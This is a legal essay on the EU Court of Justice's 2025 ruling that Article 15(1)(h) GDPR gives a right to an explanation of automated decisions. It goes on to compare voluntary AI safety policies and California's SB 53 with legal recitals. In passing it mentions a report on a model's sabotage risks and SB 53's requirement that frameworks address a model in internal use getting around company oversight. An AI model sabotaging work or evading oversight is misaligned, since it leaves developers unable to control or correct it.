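In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, gives them a right to an explanation. It did not rely on Article 22(3), where lawmakers had left the explanation out of the list of safeguards. The case concerned a phone contract for €10 a month and built on the Court's 2023 judgment about SCHUFA's credit scores.

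### What the SCHUFA judgment had settled

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the Court rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the banks made decisions. It read "decision" in Article 22(1) broadly and found support in Recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure". According to the German court, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

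The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant information about the logic behind her score. The bank would have to, but usually could not, because only SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score.

The judgment also settled a dispute about Article 22(1) by holding that people do not have to object before it protects them. The provision prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless one of the exceptions applies.

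In SCHUFA, the Court did not mention the right to an explanation when it described the safeguards that a national law authorising automated decisions must contain. It relied on Recital 71 to require sound statistical methods and protection against discrimination. It then listed the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to challenge the decision, which appear in the same sentence of the recital as the right to an explanation. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, observed that the Court had refrained from interpreting Article 15(1)(h) because the main question was about something else. After SCHUFA, a credit agency could owe people meaningful information, but it was still unclear how much.

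### A refused phone contract

A woman the Court calls CK wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract in Austria. The operator refused because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (then called Bisnode), had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her anything more.

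In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet. The agency had sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, which was not enough for her to understand how it had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the agency sent nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough, and CK then sued in the Administrative Court of Vienna. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) therefore began as a dispute about what the agency had to give CK to comply with a ruling she had already won.

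The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the company should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check because the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet its assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

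In February 2022 the Vienna court referred six questions to the Court of Justice. It asked what makes information "meaningful", whether the information CK received had to be enough for her to check it and contest the decision, and what should happen if it contained trade secrets or other people's data. It also asked about an Austrian provision that generally excluded access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA. When asked afterwards, the Vienna court said it still needed an answer.

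### From meaningful information to an explanation

The Court began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h) (paragraphs 40 to 43). The English text uses "meaningful", the Dutch a word for useful, the Romanian one for relevant, and the Spanish and Polish ones for significant. The English and German words can mean either intelligible or of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also read "logic" broadly, because the Czech version refers to procedure and the Polish to principles. It concluded that the wording covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which software uses personal data to obtain "a specific result".

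The Court then considered context (paragraphs 44 to 50), relying mainly on Article 12(1), which requires companies to give information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". It also noted that the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" appears in Articles 13 and 14, which usually apply before any decision.

Some scholars had used that repetition to argue against a right to an explanation, according to *Right to explanation* by Radtke, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich. They argued that if a company must give the same information before it decides anything, the information can only be general. The Court did not address this argument. Radtke responds that, in an earlier case about Austria's postal service, the Court held that Article 15, unlike Articles 13 and 14, gives people a genuine right of access. Radtke adds that a request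 under Article 15 would achieve little if it produced only the general description the company had already provided.

The argument from purpose (paragraphs 51 to 58) contributed most to the Court's conclusion. Article 22(3) lets people express their views on an automated decision and contest it. The Court held that, for such decisions, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people use those rights effectively. The rights would not fully protect people who could not understand the reasons for a decision before contesting it. Selbst and Powles had made much the same argument in 2017.

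The Court then wrote in paragraph 57 that, according to Recital 71, a person who faces a significant and solely automated decision "must have the right to obtain an explanation of that decision". It "therefore" held that Article 15(1)(h) gives that person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result.

The Court's paraphrase is stronger than the recital, which uses "should", as the drafting manual requires. The Court also dropped the words "reached after such assessment", which originally referred to a human assessment, so the person can ask about the software's decision whether or not anybody has reviewed it. The Court did not discuss the drafting history or the omission of the explanation from Article 22(3).

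### Did the Court need the recital?

The result would probably have been the same without Recital 71. Paragraph 56 already links the right to contest a decision with an understanding of the reasons for it, which comes close to requiring an explanation. Before he mentioned the recital, the Advocate General had argued that technical information is not meaningful unless explanations accompany it, and had cited Selbst and Powles for his functional reading of the phrase. He then noted that Recital 71 supported the same view. The Court's formal answer to the Vienna court doesn't mention the recital.

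Still, the recital helped where the argument from purpose was most open to attack. Recital 71 lists an explanation of the decision alongside the right to challenge it. It would therefore have been hard for a credit agency to argue that lawmakers left an explanation out of Article 22(3) because they thought people could contest a decision well enough by knowing what types of data count. The recital had more influence here than in the pre-ticked box case, where the articles already gave a clear answer, but less than in *Deutsche Wohnen*, where the Court used a recital to import a definition from competition law.

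The weakest point in the Court's use of the recital is that Recital 71 explains Article 22, while the Court was interpreting Article 15. A recital on a neighbouring subject does not normally help. But the two articles are closely connected. Article 15(1)(h) expressly refers to the automated decisions covered by Article 22, and the Court had just held that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to support the rights in Article 22(3). Because of this connection, the Court also did not have to add to Article 22(3) a safeguard that Parliament had proposed and the Council had moved to the recital.

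The Court's choice of Article 15 extended the right to decisions authorised by national law, because Article 15(1)(h) covers them and Article 22(3) covers only decisions based on a contract or consent. But a person must ask for information under Article 15, so that article does not require a company that refuses her a loan to volunteer its reasons. If the company ignores her request, a data protection authority can fine it up to the same maximum as for a breach of Article 22.

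This is consistent with the beef case, in which the Court held that a recital cannot itself constitute a rule. A company that withholds an explanation breaches Article 15, not Recital 71. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the old dispute as settled, which is true of the right's existence but less true of its content and scope.

### What a company has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release added that she must also be able to understand how the company used them. Sending only a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also cannot argue that its system is too complicated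 to explain.

For credit scores, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. In the earlier scorecard example, the lender could tell the refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment.

But the lender could also tell her that she would have reached the pass mark if she had lived at her address for ten years instead of four. Both statements are true, so a lender that gives only one may direct her attention to the factor it finds easier to defend. A counterfactual about her payments also doesn't show whether the lender used her postcode. The Court said that the national court could find this kind of explanation sufficient, but not that it always satisfies Article 15. *The Right to Explanation of Automated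 Decisions under the GDPR* (Palazzo, 2025) also examines whether counterfactuals can adequately explain the outputs of AI systems.

Using CK's odd results as an example, the Court said the agency had to explain any difference between its actual assessment and the one it had described to her, including how it had reached the actual result. The Advocate General had proposed requiring the agency to give her enough information to verify the logic herself, but the Court did not require this. It said she could check the accuracy of her personal data through the general right of access in another part of Article 15(1). She may therefore learn that the agency has her correct date of birth without being able to test what it told her about how her age affected the score.

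The Court held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a national court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Because the interests must be weighed case by case, the GDPR does not allow a provision like Austria's, which generally excluded access if it would compromise a trade secret.

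The Court again relied on recitals, which supported both the right to an explanation and a limit on it that benefits companies. Article 15(4) protects the rights of others only against the right to obtain a copy of one's data. Recital 63 goes further, stating that the right of access in general should not adversely affect trade secrets, but that this should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". The Court used both parts of that recital, together with Article 23 and its own earlier judgments.

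Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the judgment a pyrrhic victory for people who want to contest AI decisions, because it excludes in-depth technical information and adds a burdensome balancing procedure. The criticism is fair for consumer groups or researchers who want to test a scoring model for bias. But CK would probably find a short, accurate account of what lowered her score more useful than the formula. The balancing procedure could still hurt her, because a company can turn a simple request into more litigation by claiming a trade secret. Palazzo argues that trade secrets should justify refusing an explanation only in exceptional cases.

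### National courts before the ruling

National courts had enforced some version of the right for years. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided three cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) described this as the first time a court had recognised a GDPR right to an explanation.

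On appeal, the drivers also overcame Uber's argument that its staff reviewed the software's decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that this review was not much more than "a purely symbolic act" and so treated the decisions as solely automated, according to Fountain Court, a set of London barristers' chambers. Wachter and colleagues had warned that companies might use trivial human involvement to escape Article 22.

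Regulators were also deciding what companies had to disclose. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a fine that Sweden's data protection authority imposed on Klarna, a payments company, in March 2022. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data it used for credit decisions, such as contact and financial information. The authority held that Klarna also had to disclose the circumstances that always led to a refusal. So even before the Court's ruling, a list of inputs might not be enough for the general notice required by Articles 13 and 14.

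Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, reviewed decisions of courts and authorities across the EU. According to Mike's summary, they found that national courts disagreed about whether Article 15(1)(h) applies only to decisions covered by Article 22 or more widely. The Article's wording allows either view because it requires the information "at least in those cases".

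Courts evidently did not all require an explanation to concern the specific decision and help the person contest it, although Mike describes the case law as consistent on this. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) cites an Amsterdam appeal ruling that required a company to disclose only aggregate weights, which show how much each factor counts across all cases, and reports a similar approach by Austria's Federal Administrative Court. Disclosing only aggregate weights would now be hard to reconcile with a right to an explanation of the result in one's own case.

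### National courts since the ruling

The woman in the SCHUFA case had applied for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. SCHUFA gave the bank a score of 85.96% for her, which meant a "significantly increased to high risk", although it had no record of her missing any payments. In late 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled in her case, ordering Hesse's data protection commissioner to act against SCHUFA. According to the regional chamber of commerce IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), the court held that SCHUFA had to explain how it had produced her score, and that abstract or general information was not enough. SCHUFA did not have to disclose its algorithm.

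PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the Wiesbaden court ordered SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence on her score, explain how changes in her data would alter it, and say whether it used data about her neighbourhood. SCHUFA may keep its exact coefficients and comparison groups secret. By then it had announced a new score based on twelve criteria with published points, and the court saw no plausible reason for so much secrecy about the old one. The court allowed an appeal against the ruling, which came more than seven years after the bank refused the loan.

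Other claimants have struggled to show that there was an automated decision. In 2021, a man in Austria asked a credit agency for the logic behind his score, which a mail-order company had looked up two years earlier. The company could automatically refuse payment by instalments or on invoice to customers whose scores were too low. The Federal Administrative Court ruled for him because scores were generally decisive in that process. But Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned the ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that a specific decision had been made about him, or how it had affected him.

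That reading fits the Court of Justice's formal answer, which covers automated decisions "within the meaning of Article 22(1)". LG München II (2025), a regional court in Munich, likewise found no right to information about the logic of a score without a decision under Article 22. The reading is also sensible in principle, since a person who was never refused anything has no decision to contest. In practice, though, the retailer or bank often holds the evidence.

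Later the same month, the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) presumed in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) that a business that pays for a score has relied on it heavily, unless someone proves otherwise. A refused customer can rarely know how much a score counted in the bank's decision, so this presumption makes her case easier to prove and may determine whether she gets an explanation.

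### The right moves into the articles

EU lawmakers had meanwhile put similar rights in the operative text of newer laws. Article 86 of the 2024 AI Act contains a "right to explanation". AlgoSoc points out that the Commission's original proposal had no such right. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive and the 2024 Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps, also require explanations. The four provisions compare as follows.

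| Provision | Who must explain | Decisions covered | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform | Decisions that an automated system takes or supports | 2 December 2026 (deadline for national laws) |
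| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the AI system | Decisions based on the output of most types of high-risk system listed in Annex III | Uncertain |

The newer provisions can apply even when a decision is not solely automated. If a loan officer genuinely considers an automated assessment before refusing a customer, the customer may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR but can ask for one under the national law that implements the Consumer Credit Directive. That directive refers to the "logic" of the processing and its significance, much as the GDPR does, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* treats the GDPR as an important guide to the directive's meaning. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* may therefore also influence cases in which a human made the final decision.

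Article 86 of the AI Act has more conditions, as BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) sets out. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, wants official guidelines that link the right to the Act's complaints procedure.

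Article 86(3) limits the Article 86 right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it, so scholars disagree about how much the right adds. Radtke thinks it adds little beyond explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure, because the Court reads the GDPR broadly. *Déjà vu?* concludes that it gives people complementary protection. The second view seems better for decisions in which a human plays a real part, because the GDPR right often does not cover them.

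The start date of Article 86 is unclear. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a claimant could argue that it already applies. A company could reply that nobody can rely on a right about high-risk systems until the rules on those systems apply.

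The GDPR may also change, if Parliament and the Council agree on the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's proposal would rewrite Article 22 so that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make the contract exception easier to use. It keeps the safeguards in Article 22(3) and the words in Article 15(1)(h) on which the Court relied. But it would let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, if people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A lender might then argue that a refused applicant wants the loan, not data protection. The applicant would have a good answer, since the Court has held that Article 15(1)(h) exists mainly to help people contest automated decisions.

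## How far does a voluntary AI safety policy resemble a recital?

Recital 71 helped CK, the Austrian phone customer, because she already had a binding article whose words were open to interpretation, a court that had to consider the law's purpose, and a right to take the credit agency to court. A voluntary safety policy comes with none of these and, unlike a recital, which always belongs to a law, can exist without one.

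### What CK had

Article 15(1)(h) already obliged Dun & Bradstreet to give CK "meaningful information", so the dispute was only about how much, and the recital supported the fuller meaning. A safety policy accompanies no such article. Someone who cites its aims to argue that a developer tested a model too little is therefore in the same position as the meat company Casa, which relied on a recital with no rule to explain. The argument is stronger only if another law imposes a duty that includes a word open to interpretation, such as "reasonable" or "misleading".

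The Court of Justice had to consider the law's purpose and could consult the recitals to find it. A safety policy may never reach a court. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". In the version it replaced, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic also said it would resolve unintended ambiguities by following the judgment of that officer or the chief executive. Nothing obliges either of them to read the policy in light of its purpose.

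Anthropic (2026) gives an example from the policy's first year. The policy required certain tests every three months, and the company's own review found that it had finished the latest round three days late. It decided that the definition of the interval was ambiguous, clarified it and extended the interval to six months. The delay was minor, Anthropic disclosed it, and the company had a sensible reason for the change, because rushing made the tests worse. But the same company wrote the rule, missed the deadline, judged the lapse and changed the rule, whereas Dun & Bradstreet had no such control over the rules that applied to it.

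CK could complain to an authority and go to court. Anthropic's policy gives employees a channel for reporting suspected breaches and promises to protect them from retaliation. The company also commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If a report of a breach proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will notify its board and "may provide public notice". The policy gives members of the public no way to start any of these procedures.

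### A text with one author

A company also lacks a lawmaker's authority. Parliament and the Council are entitled to make rules for other people, and judges read recitals partly to respect what those institutions decided. Judges have no similar reason to defer to a company's aims.

In one respect, though, a policy is better evidence than a negotiated recital, because its sole author can't blame an awkward sentence on another party.

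A company can rewrite its voluntary safety policy alone. EU lawmakers would have to pass an amending law to change Recital 71 of the GDPR, and they have not changed it since 2016. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management.

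In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for the first time. The same month, it amended its policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the main danger came from users getting around the safeguards. That may well be right, but Anthropic could narrow the requirement in the month it had to comply because the policy was its own, whereas a bank that finds Article 22 of the GDPR too demanding has no power to change it.

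### Two documents on the same risks

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two documents on severe risks, one voluntary and one written to satisfy the law. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) began to require one. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy" and would reflect its view of best practice, even where that went beyond or differed from what the law required.

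Anthropic also separates its voluntary policy from legal compliance in the policy itself. In a footnote, the company says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not as any statute defines it. Where a law such as SB 53 sets its own thresholds, Anthropic addresses them in "separate compliance frameworks".

OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under the Californian law and as the public summary of the one it prepares under the EU's code of practice for AI models. OpenAI links its documents more closely than Anthropic does. It writes that the new framework and its voluntary Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness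 Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said that the new framework applied the relevant parts to specific legal obligations.

There are ordinary reasons to keep two documents. Laws set their own definitions, and OpenAI's compliance framework covers, among other things, the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A company may reasonably want a different definition for its own decisions. Separate documents also limit its legal exposure, because a regulator checking whether it has followed its compliance framework will not, on the face of it, be checking the voluntary policy.

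A company's voluntary policy can cover fewer risks than its compliance framework. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, while version 3 of its voluntary policy dropped all of these, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Cyberattacks had never been a formal category in the policy, only a capability under assessment.

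Anthropic praised the Californian law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That protection covers the commitments in a compliance framework. About two months later, the company openly gave up the best-known commitment in its voluntary policy and explained why.

### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

In version 2.2, which version 3 replaced, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. It wrote that if a model in training became too capable for the company's existing security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

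A footnote qualified this. If a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle. They also think Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

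Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans, which do not depend on what its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. A table lists both for each threshold. One threshold concerns AI that could dramatically speed up research, including AI research. For that threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, central records of its development work, better tests of its own safeguards and published reports on the risks.

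The recommendations in the industry column are stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing it would make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require roughly level 4 security on a scale from the research organisation RAND, a level meant to stop states from stealing a model. Under version 2.2, protection against theft by states was a minimum that Anthropic itself had to meet at its highest research threshold. In version 3, this protection is a recommendation to all developers, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally.

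The promise to pause became narrower. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Neither commitment applies if even one competitor is close to having such a model and cannot make that case. Commercial pressure to continue would probably be greatest in that situation.

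Anthropic has since softened the impression this left. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the commitments don't cover. Anthropic can keep that promise by considering a pause and deciding against it.

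### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

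In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and pointed out that RAND considers RAND's own highest security level "currently not possible". The company could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

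Williams and Freund also note that the old design gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold if doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet reached one of the thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

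Some critics cared less about the merits of the new policy than about what Anthropic had led them to expect. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter replied that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had told him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post, he writes that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy for any reason. He would have argued for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat changes with such suspicion.

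That is a reasonable way to run an internal policy, but people can rely on a promise only if it is hard to change, even for a good reason. Williams and Freund were somewhat negative about version 3 at first but came to see it more positively, because they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that nobody will follow. They still worry that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Their case for honesty is persuasive for future policies, but it does not address the commenter's complaint, which was about assurances that employees had already given.

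In November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, until at least January over safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the delay was six weeks and that the company moved more than 100 employees to safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described the company's actions as voluntary steps "which we hope to formalize over time". So a company may pause without a firm promise to do so, but an outsider who wanted a longer delay could not point to a rule that required it.

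### From "will" to "should"

Anthropic's rewrite moved protection against theft by states from its own requirements to its recommendations, much as the Council moved the right to an explanation from Parliament's article to a recital. The verbs also follow the EU's division between "shall" and "should". Anthropic's table uses "We will" in the company's column and "A frontier developer should" in the industry's.

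But Parliament's version of Article 20 was only a draft, so nobody lost a right when the Council moved the explanation. The pause commitment was in Anthropic's published policy for more than two years, and people may have decided to work for the company, or to trust it, partly because of the commitment. Anthropic moved it from one non-binding place to another, which may have reduced trust in the company but took away no legal right, since the commitment was never law.

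Article 15 also left a court more room for interpretation than Anthropic's policy did. It still contained a phrase general enough for the Court of Justice to find the right there. Anthropic stated in its policy that it was not committing to the industry recommendations, so a judge who read them as promises by Anthropic would contradict the text, which even a generous approach to recitals does not allow.

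### Could the voluntary policy explain the compliance framework?

Of a developer's documents, the compliance framework is most like an article, because a law may require the developer to follow it. A voluntary policy might then help interpret the framework, as Recital 71 did for Article 15. OpenAI's documents are the better test of this. OpenAI writes in its compliance framework that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable risk levels" unless further measures reduce them enough. The framework describes tiers of capability for several risks but does not define a fixed level of acceptable risk.

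A regulator could use the Preparedness Framework to interpret what OpenAI means by "acceptable". OpenAI calls it the foundation of its approach and says that the two documents together describe its practices, which sounds much like the relationship between reasons and rules. But OpenAI also warns that the Preparedness Framework may use different definitions and go beyond legal requirements. It could therefore argue that a stricter standard there was a voluntary choice rather than a legal duty it accepted. The regulator's argument would be strongest on deployment governance, such as who must approve a release, because OpenAI expressly refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for those details. OpenAI would have the better argument on how much risk is acceptable.

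The same argument would be harder to make against Anthropic. The company acknowledges that much of its compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years. But it states that its voluntary policy may differ from legal requirements, and it gives a central term a separate meaning.

Revisions also make a voluntary policy harder to treat as a recital. Lawmakers adopt a recital and its article together, so the recital shows what they had in mind at the time. A developer may rewrite its voluntary policy several times while its compliance framework stays the same. If each new version affected how the framework was read, the developer could change the framework's meaning without amending it. A court would do better to use the policy that was in force when the developer published the framework.

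Contracts also have recitals, the "whereas" clauses that often open an agreement. Under the traditional rule, courts give these clauses interpretive weight only when the operative terms are ambiguous. Kastner and Leib (2026), in *Recitals And Contract Interpretation*, argue that courts should instead read the recitals with the rest of the contract from the start. Their proposal resembles the practice of the Court of Justice, which often cites a recital without first finding an ambiguity.

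Suppose a hospital buys access to an AI model under a contract that begins "Whereas the developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities" and later requires "appropriate safeguards". Under the traditional rule, the hospital would have to show that "appropriate safeguards" is ambiguous before it could rely on the recital, which should not be difficult. Under Kastner and Leib's approach, a judge would take the recital into account even if the term looked clear.

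Their argument depends on reading one document as a whole to find out what the parties intended. The hospital and the developer both accepted the recital when they signed the contract. Nobody signs a voluntary safety policy, and it is separate from the compliance framework, so an express reference from one document to the other is especially important. A developer that wants to keep its policy out of legal arguments therefore has good reason to omit such references.

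### One promise in three drafts

The wording of a promise affects every way it might gain legal force. In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to tell the public that it tests its models for a particular danger, and its lawyers prepare three drafts of the statement. The company later releases a model before finishing the test, because a competitor has just released one.

| Draft | Wording | Has the company broken its word? |
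|---|---|---|
| Aim | "We aim to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons before we release it." | Only if it did not really try |
| Firm promise | "We will not release a new model until we have tested it for its ability to help build biological weapons." | Yes |
| Firm promise with a revision clause | The firm promise, and then: "We may change this policy at any time by publishing a new version." | Yes, unless it published a new version first |

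A revision clause can let a developer drop the test and release the model on the same day. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect, but since version 3 it has allowed itself to publish them the day they take effect. Without a revision clause, a developer could still replace the whole policy, but people who had relied on the promise would have a stronger complaint.

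Real policies can be harder to classify. One goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, began "We will establish an internal jailbreak-finding method", meaning a way to find tricks that get past a model's safeguards. Read alone, this is a firm promise. In context it is an aim, because Anthropic states that the roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments" and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. The company completed the goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

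The firmness of a promise matters less when a court uses the text to interpret another duty than when someone claims that the company broke the promise. If a law required "adequate testing", any of the three drafts would help to show that the developer thought a test for biological weapons should come before release. The Court of Justice relied on Recital 71 even though it only uses "should". Similarly, Anthropic no longer promises to protect its most capable models from theft by states, but its policy still records its view that developers of such models will probably need that protection.

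## When do US state laws bind a developer to its own framework?

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they write. The state can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027.

### Who needs a framework

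SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning. Large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have the heaviest duties.

Only large frontier developers must write a framework. Smaller ones must publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty section covers only large developers, so smaller ones don't face that penalty if they break these rules.

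AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, protection against theft of the model, the use of outside assessors and the response to incidents. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively internally, and the risk that a model in internal use will get around the company's oversight.

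The law requires a developer to describe its approach to each subject but doesn't prescribe one. Suppose one developer promises special safeguards for any model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, while another promises them only for a model that could replace a team of experts. Both then release, without those safeguards, models that give novices such help but couldn't replace a team of experts. Only the first developer has broken the law, although the models are equally dangerous.

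### A duty to comply and a duty to be truthful

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Failing to comply is a violation even if the developer has said nothing false. If a developer promises in its framework to have outside experts run a test and then skips it, it can't defend itself by saying it never claimed to have done the test.

SB 53 separately prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It also prohibits all frontier developers from making such statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. This second prohibition isn't limited to the framework, so it can apply to an interview, a blog post or a voluntary safety policy.

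The law makes an exception for a statement that the developer made in good faith, but only if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. The exception applies only to the rule on statements. It may excuse a developer for saying it had followed its framework when it reasonably but wrongly believed it had, but it doesn't excuse the failure to follow the framework.

Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for them. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the highest GDPR fine would be €20 million. The total could be larger if a court found several violations, but the statute doesn't explain how to count them. A court might treat the release of one untested model as a single violation or count each skipped test separately.

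Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a breach of the law or a substantial danger to the public. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

### How a developer can change its framework

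A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't require the justification to be a good one, so a developer that drops a test could apparently justify this by saying that its competitors have dropped it too.

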